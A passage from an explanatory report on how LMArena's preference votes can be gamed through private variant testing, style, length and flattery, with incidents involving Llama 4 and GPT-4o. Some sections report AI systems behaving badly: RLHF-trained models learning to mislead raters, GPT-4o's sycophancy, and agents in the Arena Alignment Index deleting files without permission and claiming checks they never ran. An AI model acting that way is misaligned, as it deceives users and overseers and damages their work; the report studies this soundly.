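| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain that Singh and colleagues report as 112%. On Arena's 400-point scale, the gain corresponds to about 204 points against Llama. Most of it came from the first 30%. MMLU scores fell slightly, and the researchers conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena.

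LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a machine grader and no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the live site. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. But that correlation is for existing models, and Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that it would hold for models trained to do well on such prompts. The 204 points are therefore not a forecast of an Arena score. The experiment does make it likely that Arena's data is valuable to a developer, because a 26-point gain on 500 prompts is too large to be due to chance.

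Overfitting is harder to establish from these figures. MMLU tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions, so it does not test how well a model answers open-ended requests. Its scores also fell more with 30% Arena data than with 70%, which we wouldn't expect if Arena data steadily damaged the model's knowledge. The model may have become better at conversation in general, or only at the kind Arena's visitors have. It may also have learned from good answers in the Arena data, whatever the prompts were. Singh and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by having people judge the models on open-ended prompts from another source.

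### Is pleasing millions of voters simply improvement?

In an introduction to the site, LMArena calls it "a positive thing" when testing and data help models optimise for millions of people's preferences. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it also argues that any non-trivial rise in an Arena score must come from substantial improvements to the model. Some of this argument's premises are much stronger than others.

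A developer can prepare for LMArena without the exact prompts if it knows what kinds of things visitors ask and which answers they like. It can use that knowledge to improve its model or just to please visitors. LMArena says that no model can predict what visitors will ask, because about 70% of each month's prompts are new. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. Memorised answers could therefore account for only a small part of a score, and LMArena limits how many votes count on the most repeated prompts.

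LMArena also argues that its votes are high quality because unpaid visitors vote out of genuine interest. These visitors don't face the time limits that Google's contractors described. But sincere voters can be wrong, and people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Even GDPval's experts, in fields they knew well, needed more than an hour for each comparison.

The argument also holds only if Arena's voters resemble the people who will use the model. Singh and colleagues say that software developers are overrepresented among the site's users. They cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, which excluded many contracts and reports. Its users have become more varied in language, with the share of prompts in English falling from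 over 80% in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025.

Even when voters are perfectly representative, a vote records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of voters slightly prefer a new, chattier version of a model, and the other 40% find it too irritating to use. The new version would score about 70 points above the old one, although the change may have done more harm than good.

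Another assumption is that the answer people prefer when they read it is also the one that helps them most afterwards. People can vote for an answer because it flatters them, even if it doesn't help them. This problem arose with GPT-4o, and the next section discusses it along with Llama 4.

The argument is most convincing when visitors can test an answer themselves. Someone who asks for a website can click its buttons to see whether they work, so a model that learns to win such votes will probably learn to build working websites, though these could still have hidden faults such as poor security. But visitors usually can't test an answer about whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a model could win that vote with an answer that merely sounds confident.

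## How style and expectation affect ratings

A rater may prefer an answer because it is correct, because its presentation makes it easier to use, or because its presentation makes it seem better than it is. A vote doesn't record the reason, so a developer who trains a model to win votes can end up making its answers more correct, easier to use, or more misleading about their quality.

### When the same table helps and misleads

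Suppose someone asks how much paint they need for the walls of a room that is 4 by 5 metres and 2.5 metres high. The walls have an area of 45 square metres, so two coats of a paint that covers 10 square metres per litre would take 9 litres. One model replies "about 9 litres". Another allows for only one coat and gives a neat table of wall area, coverage and coats, with "4.5 litres" in bold at the bottom.

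A person who reads the whole table can spot the mistake and double the figure, but someone who looks only at the bold total sees a number that appears to come from a careful calculation. Because the table's effect depends on how much of it a person reads, nobody could tell from the answer alone whether it helps readers or merely persuades them.

Evaluators can separate the two effects by testing what readers understand. Suppose that without tables, readers accept 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If adding tables changes these figures to 85% and 25%, the tables help readers tell right from wrong. If the figures become 85% and 55%, the tables only make readers more willing to believe an answer. A preference vote could favour the tables in both cases.

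### Length, confidence and flattery

Most of the basic experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-4 to give shorter or longer answers. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be brief and 64.3% when it was told to write at length. The judge was also GPT-4, so the experiment measured a model's preferences. The best evidence about people's preferences on length comes from Arena's votes, discussed below.

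In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write more or less assertively and compared ordinary raters' error reports with experts'. The ordinary raters missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive.

People can also prefer flattery to accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct answer. In 2025, Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants rated flattering replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, even though those replies left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

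Training on human approval can strengthen these effects. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18.3 points on programming. This happened even though nobody had asked the model to deceive. The models were small by today's standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But the time limits were realistic, since raters for the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average.

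Wrong answers have also won votes on Arena. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings and runs a competing leaderboard, describes a winning answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has 117.

Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them, and called those votes wrong. Disagreement alone is weak evidence of error, because the best answer to many Arena prompts is a matter of taste, and even the Remote Labor Index's trained raters disagreed with one another on 43.1% of comparisons between agents. The cake pan example is better evidence because anyone can check it.

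### Appearance and accuracy in GDPval

Experts who spend an hour on a comparison also respond to appearance. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was stronger on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. The results by file type showed the same split, with GPT-5 doing better on plain-text deliverables and Claude on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. They caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the others, so file type may not be the whole explanation.

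Much of the reward for appearance was probably fair, since a client would have had to fix the formatting errors in GPT-5's slides. Graders may also have rewarded polish that made no difference to the client. We can't tell from the experts' explanations how much each counted, because the researchers gave every losing deliverable at most one label, so a slide deck with a wrong total and an ugly layout would count under only one fault.

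To test the effect of layout directly, evaluators could put GPT-5's content into Claude's layout and ask new graders to compare the result with the original. If the win rate rose, the layout would be the cause. They could then find out whether the better layout helped by asking other experts to use each version for its intended job, such as presenting the slides or updating the spreadsheet.

### Ratings follow what people expect

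Raters can also be influenced before they see any answer. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, recruited 162 people in the United States and gave each of them one of six models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Participants first read a page describing the model's abilities. A third read an accurate description, a third read a description of a better model, and the rest read a description of a worse one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5.

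The description alone changed participants' ratings before they had used the model.

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the real model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Worse than the real model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Participants then worked with the model on an image, a message to an employer and some humorous acronyms. Afterwards the gap between the groups was narrower but had not closed. The quality of the work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no detectable effect. GPT-5 graded the work, and human raters checked a sample.

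The description did change how people worked. On the acronyms, people with inflated expectations gave the model more orders and collaborated with it less. Their final answers were also closer to the model's wording, with a similarity of 0.32 compared with 0.17 for people with low expectations.

Morabito and colleagues then examined why people's opinions changed during the session. The significant predictors were whether the model had met people's expectations and how much confidence they had gained in working with it. The quality of the work was not a significant predictor. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the descriptions, which the researchers assigned at random. The same people reported their expectations, confidence and opinions in questionnaires, so someone in a good mood might have given high marks on all three. With only 162 participants, the study could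 also have missed a modest effect of quality.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure how well expectations are managed at least as much as they measure the model. Their experiment doesn't establish this for Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers, so high hopes for AI in general would apply to both equally. Expectations could still affect a vote if the visitor recognised a model by its style.

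The finding applies more directly to ratings of a named product, such as those in a customer survey. It may also matter for the Remote Labor Index, whose grading isn't blind. The index's organisers could measure the effect by showing some raters the same work with the labels swapped.

A leaderboard can also create these expectations. The reasoning and creativity scores in the experiment's descriptions came from models' ranks on LMArena, so a high rank there could lead users to rate a model more favorably elsewhere.

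### How style control works

Style control is Arena's statistical adjustment for differences in presentation. The organisers introduced it in August 2024 with the blog post *Does Style Matter?*. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model, which otherwise predicts each vote only from the two models' strengths, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)).

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature (length, lists, headings or bold text). Each c measures how strongly voters favour that feature. A computer estimates the c's and the models' strengths together from all the votes. The style-controlled ranking then uses only the strengths, so it estimates which model would win if the answers had the same length and formatting.

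For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

A 150-word answer compared with a 50-word one counts the same as a 1,500-word answer compared with a 500-word one. The organisers then rescaled each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers. The 2024 estimates give the effect of one unit on ratings.

| Feature | c | Win rate if the models are equally strong | Arena points |
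|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 |

Length mattered far more than formatting. An advantage of 43 points is large at the top of the text leaderboard, where 15 points separated first place from tenth in September 2026.

The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

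### What style control can't remove

Style control can adjust only for features that someone has measured. Its four original terms do not cover flattery, jokes, emojis or a confident tone, so if a model wins votes by praising the user, its estimated strength will include most of that advantage.

The effects of features that occur together are also difficult to separate. When the organisers left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the higher coefficient included some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length may likewise include some of the effect of a feature that nobody measured, such as completeness.

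Style control can penalise a better model. Suppose model X's answers are typically one unit longer than model Y's because X includes details that users need, and voters therefore prefer X 56.2% of the time. If the coefficient for length is 0.249, style control will attribute the whole advantage to length and rate the two models as equal. The result would be the same if the extra text were compliments instead of useful details.

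The adjustment also gives each feature the same weight on every prompt. A numbered list helps someone follow a recipe but adds little to a condolence letter. The coefficient is an average over both, so it will correct too much for some prompts and too little for others.

Arena accepts that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because clear communication is part of a good answer. It therefore helps to compare the style-adjusted ranking with the unadjusted one. If a model falls sharply after the adjustment, its lead depended on length or formatting, and someone has to read the answers to judge whether these features helped users.

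### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and publicised its high position on LMArena. LMArena had ranked a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed its rank applied to the public model.

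Users soon noticed that the public version of Maverick lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the experimental version on LMArena. LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. Digital Watch reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more engaging than the public version's. Surge AI describes one reply in which Maverick used bullet points, bold text and emojis but never answered a simple question.

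Meta said it had built the experimental version to explore ways to improve conversation and had never hidden it. Its executives denied that the company had trained on test data but acknowledged that performance varied between platforms. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the public versions would need time to stabilise.

LMArena partly blamed Meta's labelling, saying in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised for human preference (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also promised to revise its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible, and to test the public version of the model, which then entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

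Style control had not shown how large this gap was. When the experimental version first appeared, the adjustment lowered its rank only from second to fifth. Either voters liked it mostly for things the adjustment didn't measure, such as its tone, or it really was better than the public model in some ways. The published comparisons can't separate these explanations, because tone and content varied together. LMArena could have tested them by rewriting the experimental version's answers in the public version's tone and collecting new votes.

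The rank was misleading whichever explanation is right, because even if every vote was a sound judgement of the experimental version, people were using the rank to decide whether to download a different model.

### GPT-4o

Later that month, OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

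OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

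Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so it had no score to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Collecting more user ratings of the same kind would not have prevented the mistake, because they would only have measured more precisely what OpenAI already knew, that users liked the model. The testers' comments were more useful because they judged how the model behaved as well as whether they enjoyed its replies. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good.

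Meta's customised model was misleading because people couldn't get it, whereas OpenAI gave its over-optimised model to users. A leaderboard can require developers to submit the version they release, which would prevent the first problem but not the second.

### Adding checked facts to votes

In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, to account for some of what voters miss. Software picks comparisons at random and extracts the claims that can be checked on the web. Search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena calibrates these estimates against verified examples. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

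Arena then fits one set of strengths to both kinds of result, with a default weight of 25% for facts and 75% for votes. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes against B but only 45% of the factual comparisons. With only these two models, A's combined result is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 45% = 56.25%.

Its lead falls from about 70 points to 44.

By the launch, Arena had checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 comparisons on its text leaderboard and judged 87% of them true. The average answer contained five claims, so if errors were independent, about half of such answers would include at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would make the actual share lower.

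Models that voters preferred were only slightly more factual. As Arena gave more weight to facts, OpenAI and Grok models rose or held steady, while Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which was in the top ten on votes in September, fell sharply, so its rank on votes was a poor guide to its accuracy. This doesn't prove that its style fooled voters, because they may have preferred its answers for good reasons unrelated to facts.

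The factual score also has gaps. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true, and beats one whose claims are false. This avoids penalising a model for not making checkable claims, so Arena relies on the votes to penalise unhelpful answers. Because the score is an average, adding easy facts to an answer also makes an error count for less. Four true claims and one false one average 80%, and adding five trivial true claims raises that to 90%. The check would also miss the fault in model Y's note to the tenants, because leaving out a fact is not a false claim.

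### What agents do out of sight

Appearance is an even worse guide to quality when the model is an agent. After the agent has run dozens of commands, the user may see only a closing message saying that the work is finished and tested. Arena recorded 128,244 agent sessions in one week, and the agent used at least one tool in 75.6% of them. Writing code was the most common task, followed by research.

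One remedy is to test a product by using it. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a study from November 2026, Arena had agents evaluate applications this way. Arena then trained a model using only the rewards from these tests, and the model gained 50 Arena points, equivalent to winning about 57% of comparisons with its earlier version. Voters favored the model for building applications that worked better, which supports the view that votes are more trustworthy when people can try the result.

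The Arena Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on October 8, 2026, uses 90,000 real sessions to compare 27 models on conduct that testing an agent's finished product would not reveal, such as lying about its work or doing damage along the way. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not.

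A false claim to have run a test is relatively easy to establish, because the session record shows which commands the agent ran. Whether the agent had permission to delete a file can depend on how someone reads a vague request. Anyone building an overall index also has to decide how many false claims are as bad as one file deleted without permission, and a different choice could reorder the models, just as different weights can in a rubric.

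The index covers about 3,300 sessions per model on average, which is enough to compare common failures. But if a model deleted files without permission once in 1,000 sessions, Arena would expect to see only about three cases, and chance could easily make that model look safer than one with half the failure rate.

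## What is gained by testing many versions and publishing the best

Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena before one of its models appeared in second place. A developer can gain from such testing because some variants get lucky votes and because voters actually prefer some variants to others. New votes remove the gain from luck but not the gain from real preference.

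### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1400. Different voters judge each copy, on different prompts and against different opponents, so the ten scores differ. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will usually be above 1400, even though every vote was honest.

The error grows with the number of copies and with the noise, meaning the standard deviation of the errors in the scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single copy has an 84.1% chance of scoring less than one standard deviation above its true score. The chance that at least one of ten copies scores higher than that is 1 − 0.841^10, or about 82%. On average, the highest of ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations too high, and the highest of 50 is 2.25.

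Singh and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the noise in Arena scores. After n votes in evenly matched comparisons, the standard error of a model's strength is about 2/√n. One unit of strength is 173.7 Arena points, so the standard error is about 347/√n points, or 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### Luck and real differences

Variants are rarely identical, because developers change the training data or settings between them. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise is also 10 points. The standard deviation of the measured scores is then √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, and the highest will on average be

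1.54 × 14.1 = 21.8 points

above the developer's average variant. As in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the part that lasts is proportional to the share of the variance that is real:

21.8 × 100 / (100 + 100) = 10.9 points.

The other 10.9 points are luck. If the variants had been identical, the gain would have been 15.4 points and none of it would have lasted.

| Variants tested | Gain if identical, all luck | Gain if they differ | Part that lasts |
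|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 21.8 | 10.9 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 31.8 | 15.9 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. Going from one variant to three adds more than going from ten to 50.

The lasting part of the gain reflects what Arena's voters like, which may not be what makes a model useful. If half of the real variance came from usefulness and half from an unrelated feature such as a chatty tone, the winner of the ten would be only 5.4 points more useful than the average variant. Another 5.4 points would come from tone, and new votes from the same kind of visitor would not remove them.

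### What new votes can and can't remove

If Arena scores a variant only on votes cast after the developer chose it, the gain from luck disappears at once. Hays and colleagues say that private testing gives developers no advantage from noise as long as the test votes do not count towards the public ranking.

If Arena instead adds the new votes to the old ones, the gain from luck shrinks gradually. In the example with ten different variants, each had 1,200 test votes. After 1,200 new votes, about half of the 10.9 points gained by luck would remain, and after 10,800 new votes, about a tenth. Leading models receive tens of thousands of votes, so luck from private testing matters mostly in the first days after a release.

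### The audit of private testing

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena had removed private tests from the data it released, so the researchers also used a script to collect 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. The script asked the anonymous models which models they were and who had trained them. Arena discards such conversations, and the script voted only for ties, so it should have had little or no effect on the ranking.

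On the main leaderboard, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

These counts rely on models' answers about their own identity, which aren't always correct. For example, some of LMArena's own experimental systems gave their name as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. Another company's model built on Meta's Llama could also have given its name as Llama. But 17 of the 27 variants gave the name Meta or Llama at least ten times each, and LMArena didn't dispute the figure in its reply.

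The researchers suspect that the practice began before the period their data covers. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. They consider it unlikely that one company could take first place twice in a week without testing several variants at once. This is weaker evidence than the counts, since Google could have had two models ready for other reasons.

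Testing private variants also gives developers data. Cohere increased its share of the prompts from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three, and its training experiment suggests that such data is valuable.

### Unequal sampling and retirement

Some developers' models appeared far more often than those of others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in about 34% of the comparisons the researchers collected. The highest figure for xAI was 22.0%, for Meta 17.9%, for the non-profit Allen AI 3.4% and for the small company Reka 3.3%.

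These figures are each the highest of several noisy measurements. OpenAI's 34% is 34 appearances in 100 comparisons on one day, and companies with more models had more chances of an unusually high day. This exaggerates the difference between companies but can't explain a tenfold gap. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

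The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Open-weight models (87.8%) and fully open-source models (89%) were somewhat more likely to be retired than proprietary ones (80%).

Retiring a model can distort a ranking if visitors' questions change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models, of which B beat D 90% of the time on one kind of task but 20% on another. The first thousand comparisons used mostly the first task, and the next thousand mostly the second. When the researchers retired D halfway through, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses, so it ranked too high. Because the researchers chose the win rates, the simulation doesn't show how much retiring models changed Arena's actual ranking.

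### Two live tests

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two pairs of Cohere's own models to see how far apart the scores within each pair would be. One pair was two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The other was two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests.

| Pair | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
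| Identical copies | 1069 (+19/−23) | 1052 (+21/−22) | 4 |
| Different variants | 1097 (+29/−25) | 1059 (+18/−23) | 9 |

The numbers in brackets are confidence intervals. They imply noise of about 11 points in each copy's score, so two identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. A gap of that size is an ordinary result of chance, as LMArena said. It also illustrates the researchers' point, because a developer who published only the higher score would have gained 8.5 points over the average of the two without improving the model.

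Voters probably preferred the higher-scoring variant in the second pair. The two variants' intervals overlap slightly, but their scores differed by 38 points, which exceeds the margin of error for the difference, about 31 points. Much of that lead would probably have survived new votes. The test shows that a developer can use Arena to find the variant Arena voters like best, which LMArena considers a benefit of private testing.

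### How large is the gain?

Singh and colleagues report two different gains from their simulation. In their summary of findings, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because testing more variants should increase the gain. The 100 points may be left over from an earlier version, because LMArena criticised the original simulation for drawing scores directly from a normal distribution, whereas the later text describes simulated votes and a fitted Bradley-Terry model.

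The gain from publishing the best variant depends on how much the variants' scores differ. Gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, and gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of 27.

An appendix to the paper separates luck from real differences. It estimates a gain of 17.7 points from publishing the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. This estimate approximates the expected maximum of N draws as √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which gives 2.80 for 50 variants. The exact value is 2.25, which reduces the gain to 14.3 points.

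The appendix also covers variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and puts the gain from testing 50 of them at about 56 points. The exact calculation gives 47 points, of which 43 would last. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain "bias" and say that it does not vanish with more votes. The 43 points are a bias if the score is meant to describe the developer's average variant, but not if it is meant to describe the one released, because voters really do like that variant more.

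### LMArena's reply

LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, so the result was not evidence about Arena. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. For its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena simulated identical submissions using real Arena data. In the note, it accuses the researchers of confusing luck with real differences between variants, and says that helping developers select the best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

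LMArena and the researchers have similar estimates of the gain from luck alone. LMArena's estimate is 11 points, about three fewer than the researchers' appendix implies once its approximation is corrected. LMArena called the effect minimal, but 11 points can matter when scores are close together. In Arena's September 2026 table, 11 more points would have lifted the tenth model to fourth place.

The real spread between variants is much less certain. The 38-point gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B variants suggests a standard deviation of about 24 points after allowing for noise, but one pair is too few for a reliable estimate. Arena has the scores of many private variants and could publish their spread without naming the developers.

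LMArena also said that the live tests' confidence intervals overlapped and that the researchers had left the intervals out. The later version of the paper includes them.

On fairness, LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as it liked if LMArena had the capacity, and that large companies test more because they build more models. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This comparison leaves out Meta and Google, which had the most private variants in the audit.

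LMArena denied having an unstated policy and said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants. Both sides may be partly right, since the rules could have been public without making clear to smaller developers that they could test several variants at once.

LMArena had said earlier that its policy prevented developers from simply reporting their highest test score, because it published a score only for the model they released. The blogger Willison (2025) replied in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this missed the point, since a developer could still test dozens of models and release only the winner. New votes on the winner would remove the effect of luck on its score, but readers still wouldn't know how many variants had lost.

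Singh and colleagues had their own interest in the outcome, since most worked at Cohere, whose Command A model then ranked 19th. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed a Cohere model less often than proprietary ones. Sara Hooker, the head of Cohere's research lab, answered some of LMArena's objections on X. "We want changes to the arena," she said in BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”*.

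### Copies that stay on the leaderboard

A developer can also benefit from luck by releasing several nearly identical models and leaving them all on the leaderboard. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, there are 14 models and its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

Hays and colleagues proved that an extra copy of a model helps its developer when the model has a realistic but uncertain chance of leading a ranking the developer cares about, provided there are enough models and votes. The copy also changes the competition, because every other model is now compared with it, but with enough votes this effect is smaller than the benefit of an extra chance at a lucky result.

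To measure the benefit, researchers treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as true and simulated new votes, adding one to five copies of each model in turn. Some models rose seven or more places with just one added copy. Gains were larger on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which averaged no more than 30 votes per pair of models.

Publishing every score would not prevent this, because all the copies are already public. Hays and colleagues propose a defence that removes most of the benefit: developers rank their own models before they see the votes. They also see a use for private testing here, since a developer needs far fewer votes to find the best of its few models than Arena needs to rank hundreds.

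### What the critics requested and what Arena adopted

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every variant's score, limit private testing, choose comparisons more fairly, retire models evenly and list every model it retired. LMArena made a separate promise about new votes. Arena adopted some of the measures Singh and colleagues had asked for in its April 2026 policy.

| Issue | Request or promise in 2025 | Policy of April 2026 |
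|---|---|---|
| Scores of private variants | The critics wanted all of them published permanently | Arena gives them only to the developer, who may withdraw a variant during testing |
| Number of variants | The critics suggested a limit, such as three at a time | No fixed limit, subject to Arena's capacity |
| New votes after release | LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel | Arena marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until it has "enough" new votes |
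| Identical models | Not among the critics' five main requests | Developers who release a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical |
| Retirement | The critics wanted the weakest 30% retired in each group of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, with a public list | Arena publishes a list but has no quotas |
| Choice of comparisons | The critics wanted Arena to favour pairs whose results were most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with more for new and leading ones |

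The critics made the least progress on disclosure and limits. In the earlier example, a limit of three variants instead of 27 would have reduced the gain from 28.3 points to 12.0. But if the limit applied only to variants tested at the same time, a developer could test three, withdraw them and test three more, so Arena would also have to limit the total for each release.

The rule on new votes is broader than LMArena's promise because it applies even if a developer tested only one variant. It is also vaguer because it does not specify how many votes are enough or whether the test votes still count. If they do, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 test votes leaves 60% of the gain from luck, or about 8.6 of the original 14.3 points for 50 identical variants.

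Requiring written confirmation addresses the problem with Llama 4, in which Meta released a different model from the one voters had ranked. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The requirement covers models that developers offer to the public on Arena before their official release. It does not correct for luck or selection, because a developer can truthfully confirm that it is releasing the best of 27 variants.

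### What the leaderboard is for

More data could settle some of the disputed questions, such as how many variants each developer tested, how widely the variants' true scores varied and whether smaller developers knew the rules. In 2026, Fleisig and colleagues still described the extent of the concerns as debated.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Suppose company A's variants are on average 5 points weaker than company B's, but A tests ten and releases the best, while B tests only one. If the variants differ as in the earlier example, A's released model will on average be 5.9 points stronger than B's, even after new votes have removed the luck from the scores.

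Someone choosing between the two released models would want A ranked first, because voters prefer its model. The ranking misleads an investor who wants to know which company is better at building models, since A is ahead only because it tested more variants.

LMArena considers the issue from the perspective of someone choosing a model. In a statement reported by The Logic, it said that testing helps developers find the variant its community likes best and that this doesn't bias the leaderboard. The Decoder quotes Hooker's reply that Arena's "outsized influence demands scientific integrity". She is concerned about whether developers compete on equal terms and whether their progress is real.

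Developers would have to choose among variants even without Arena. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a company usually finishes training with several candidates that are good at different things. If one company chooses using Arena's votes and another using a test of factual accuracy, the first company's model will probably rank higher on Arena, but the second's may be more reliable.

Willison suggests a footnote beside each leading model that gives the number of variants its developer tested and all their scores. The ranking could stay the same for people choosing a model, and others could see how much selection went into it. Because poor results would become public, developers might test fewer early models on Arena, which would leave visitors with fewer unreleased models to try.
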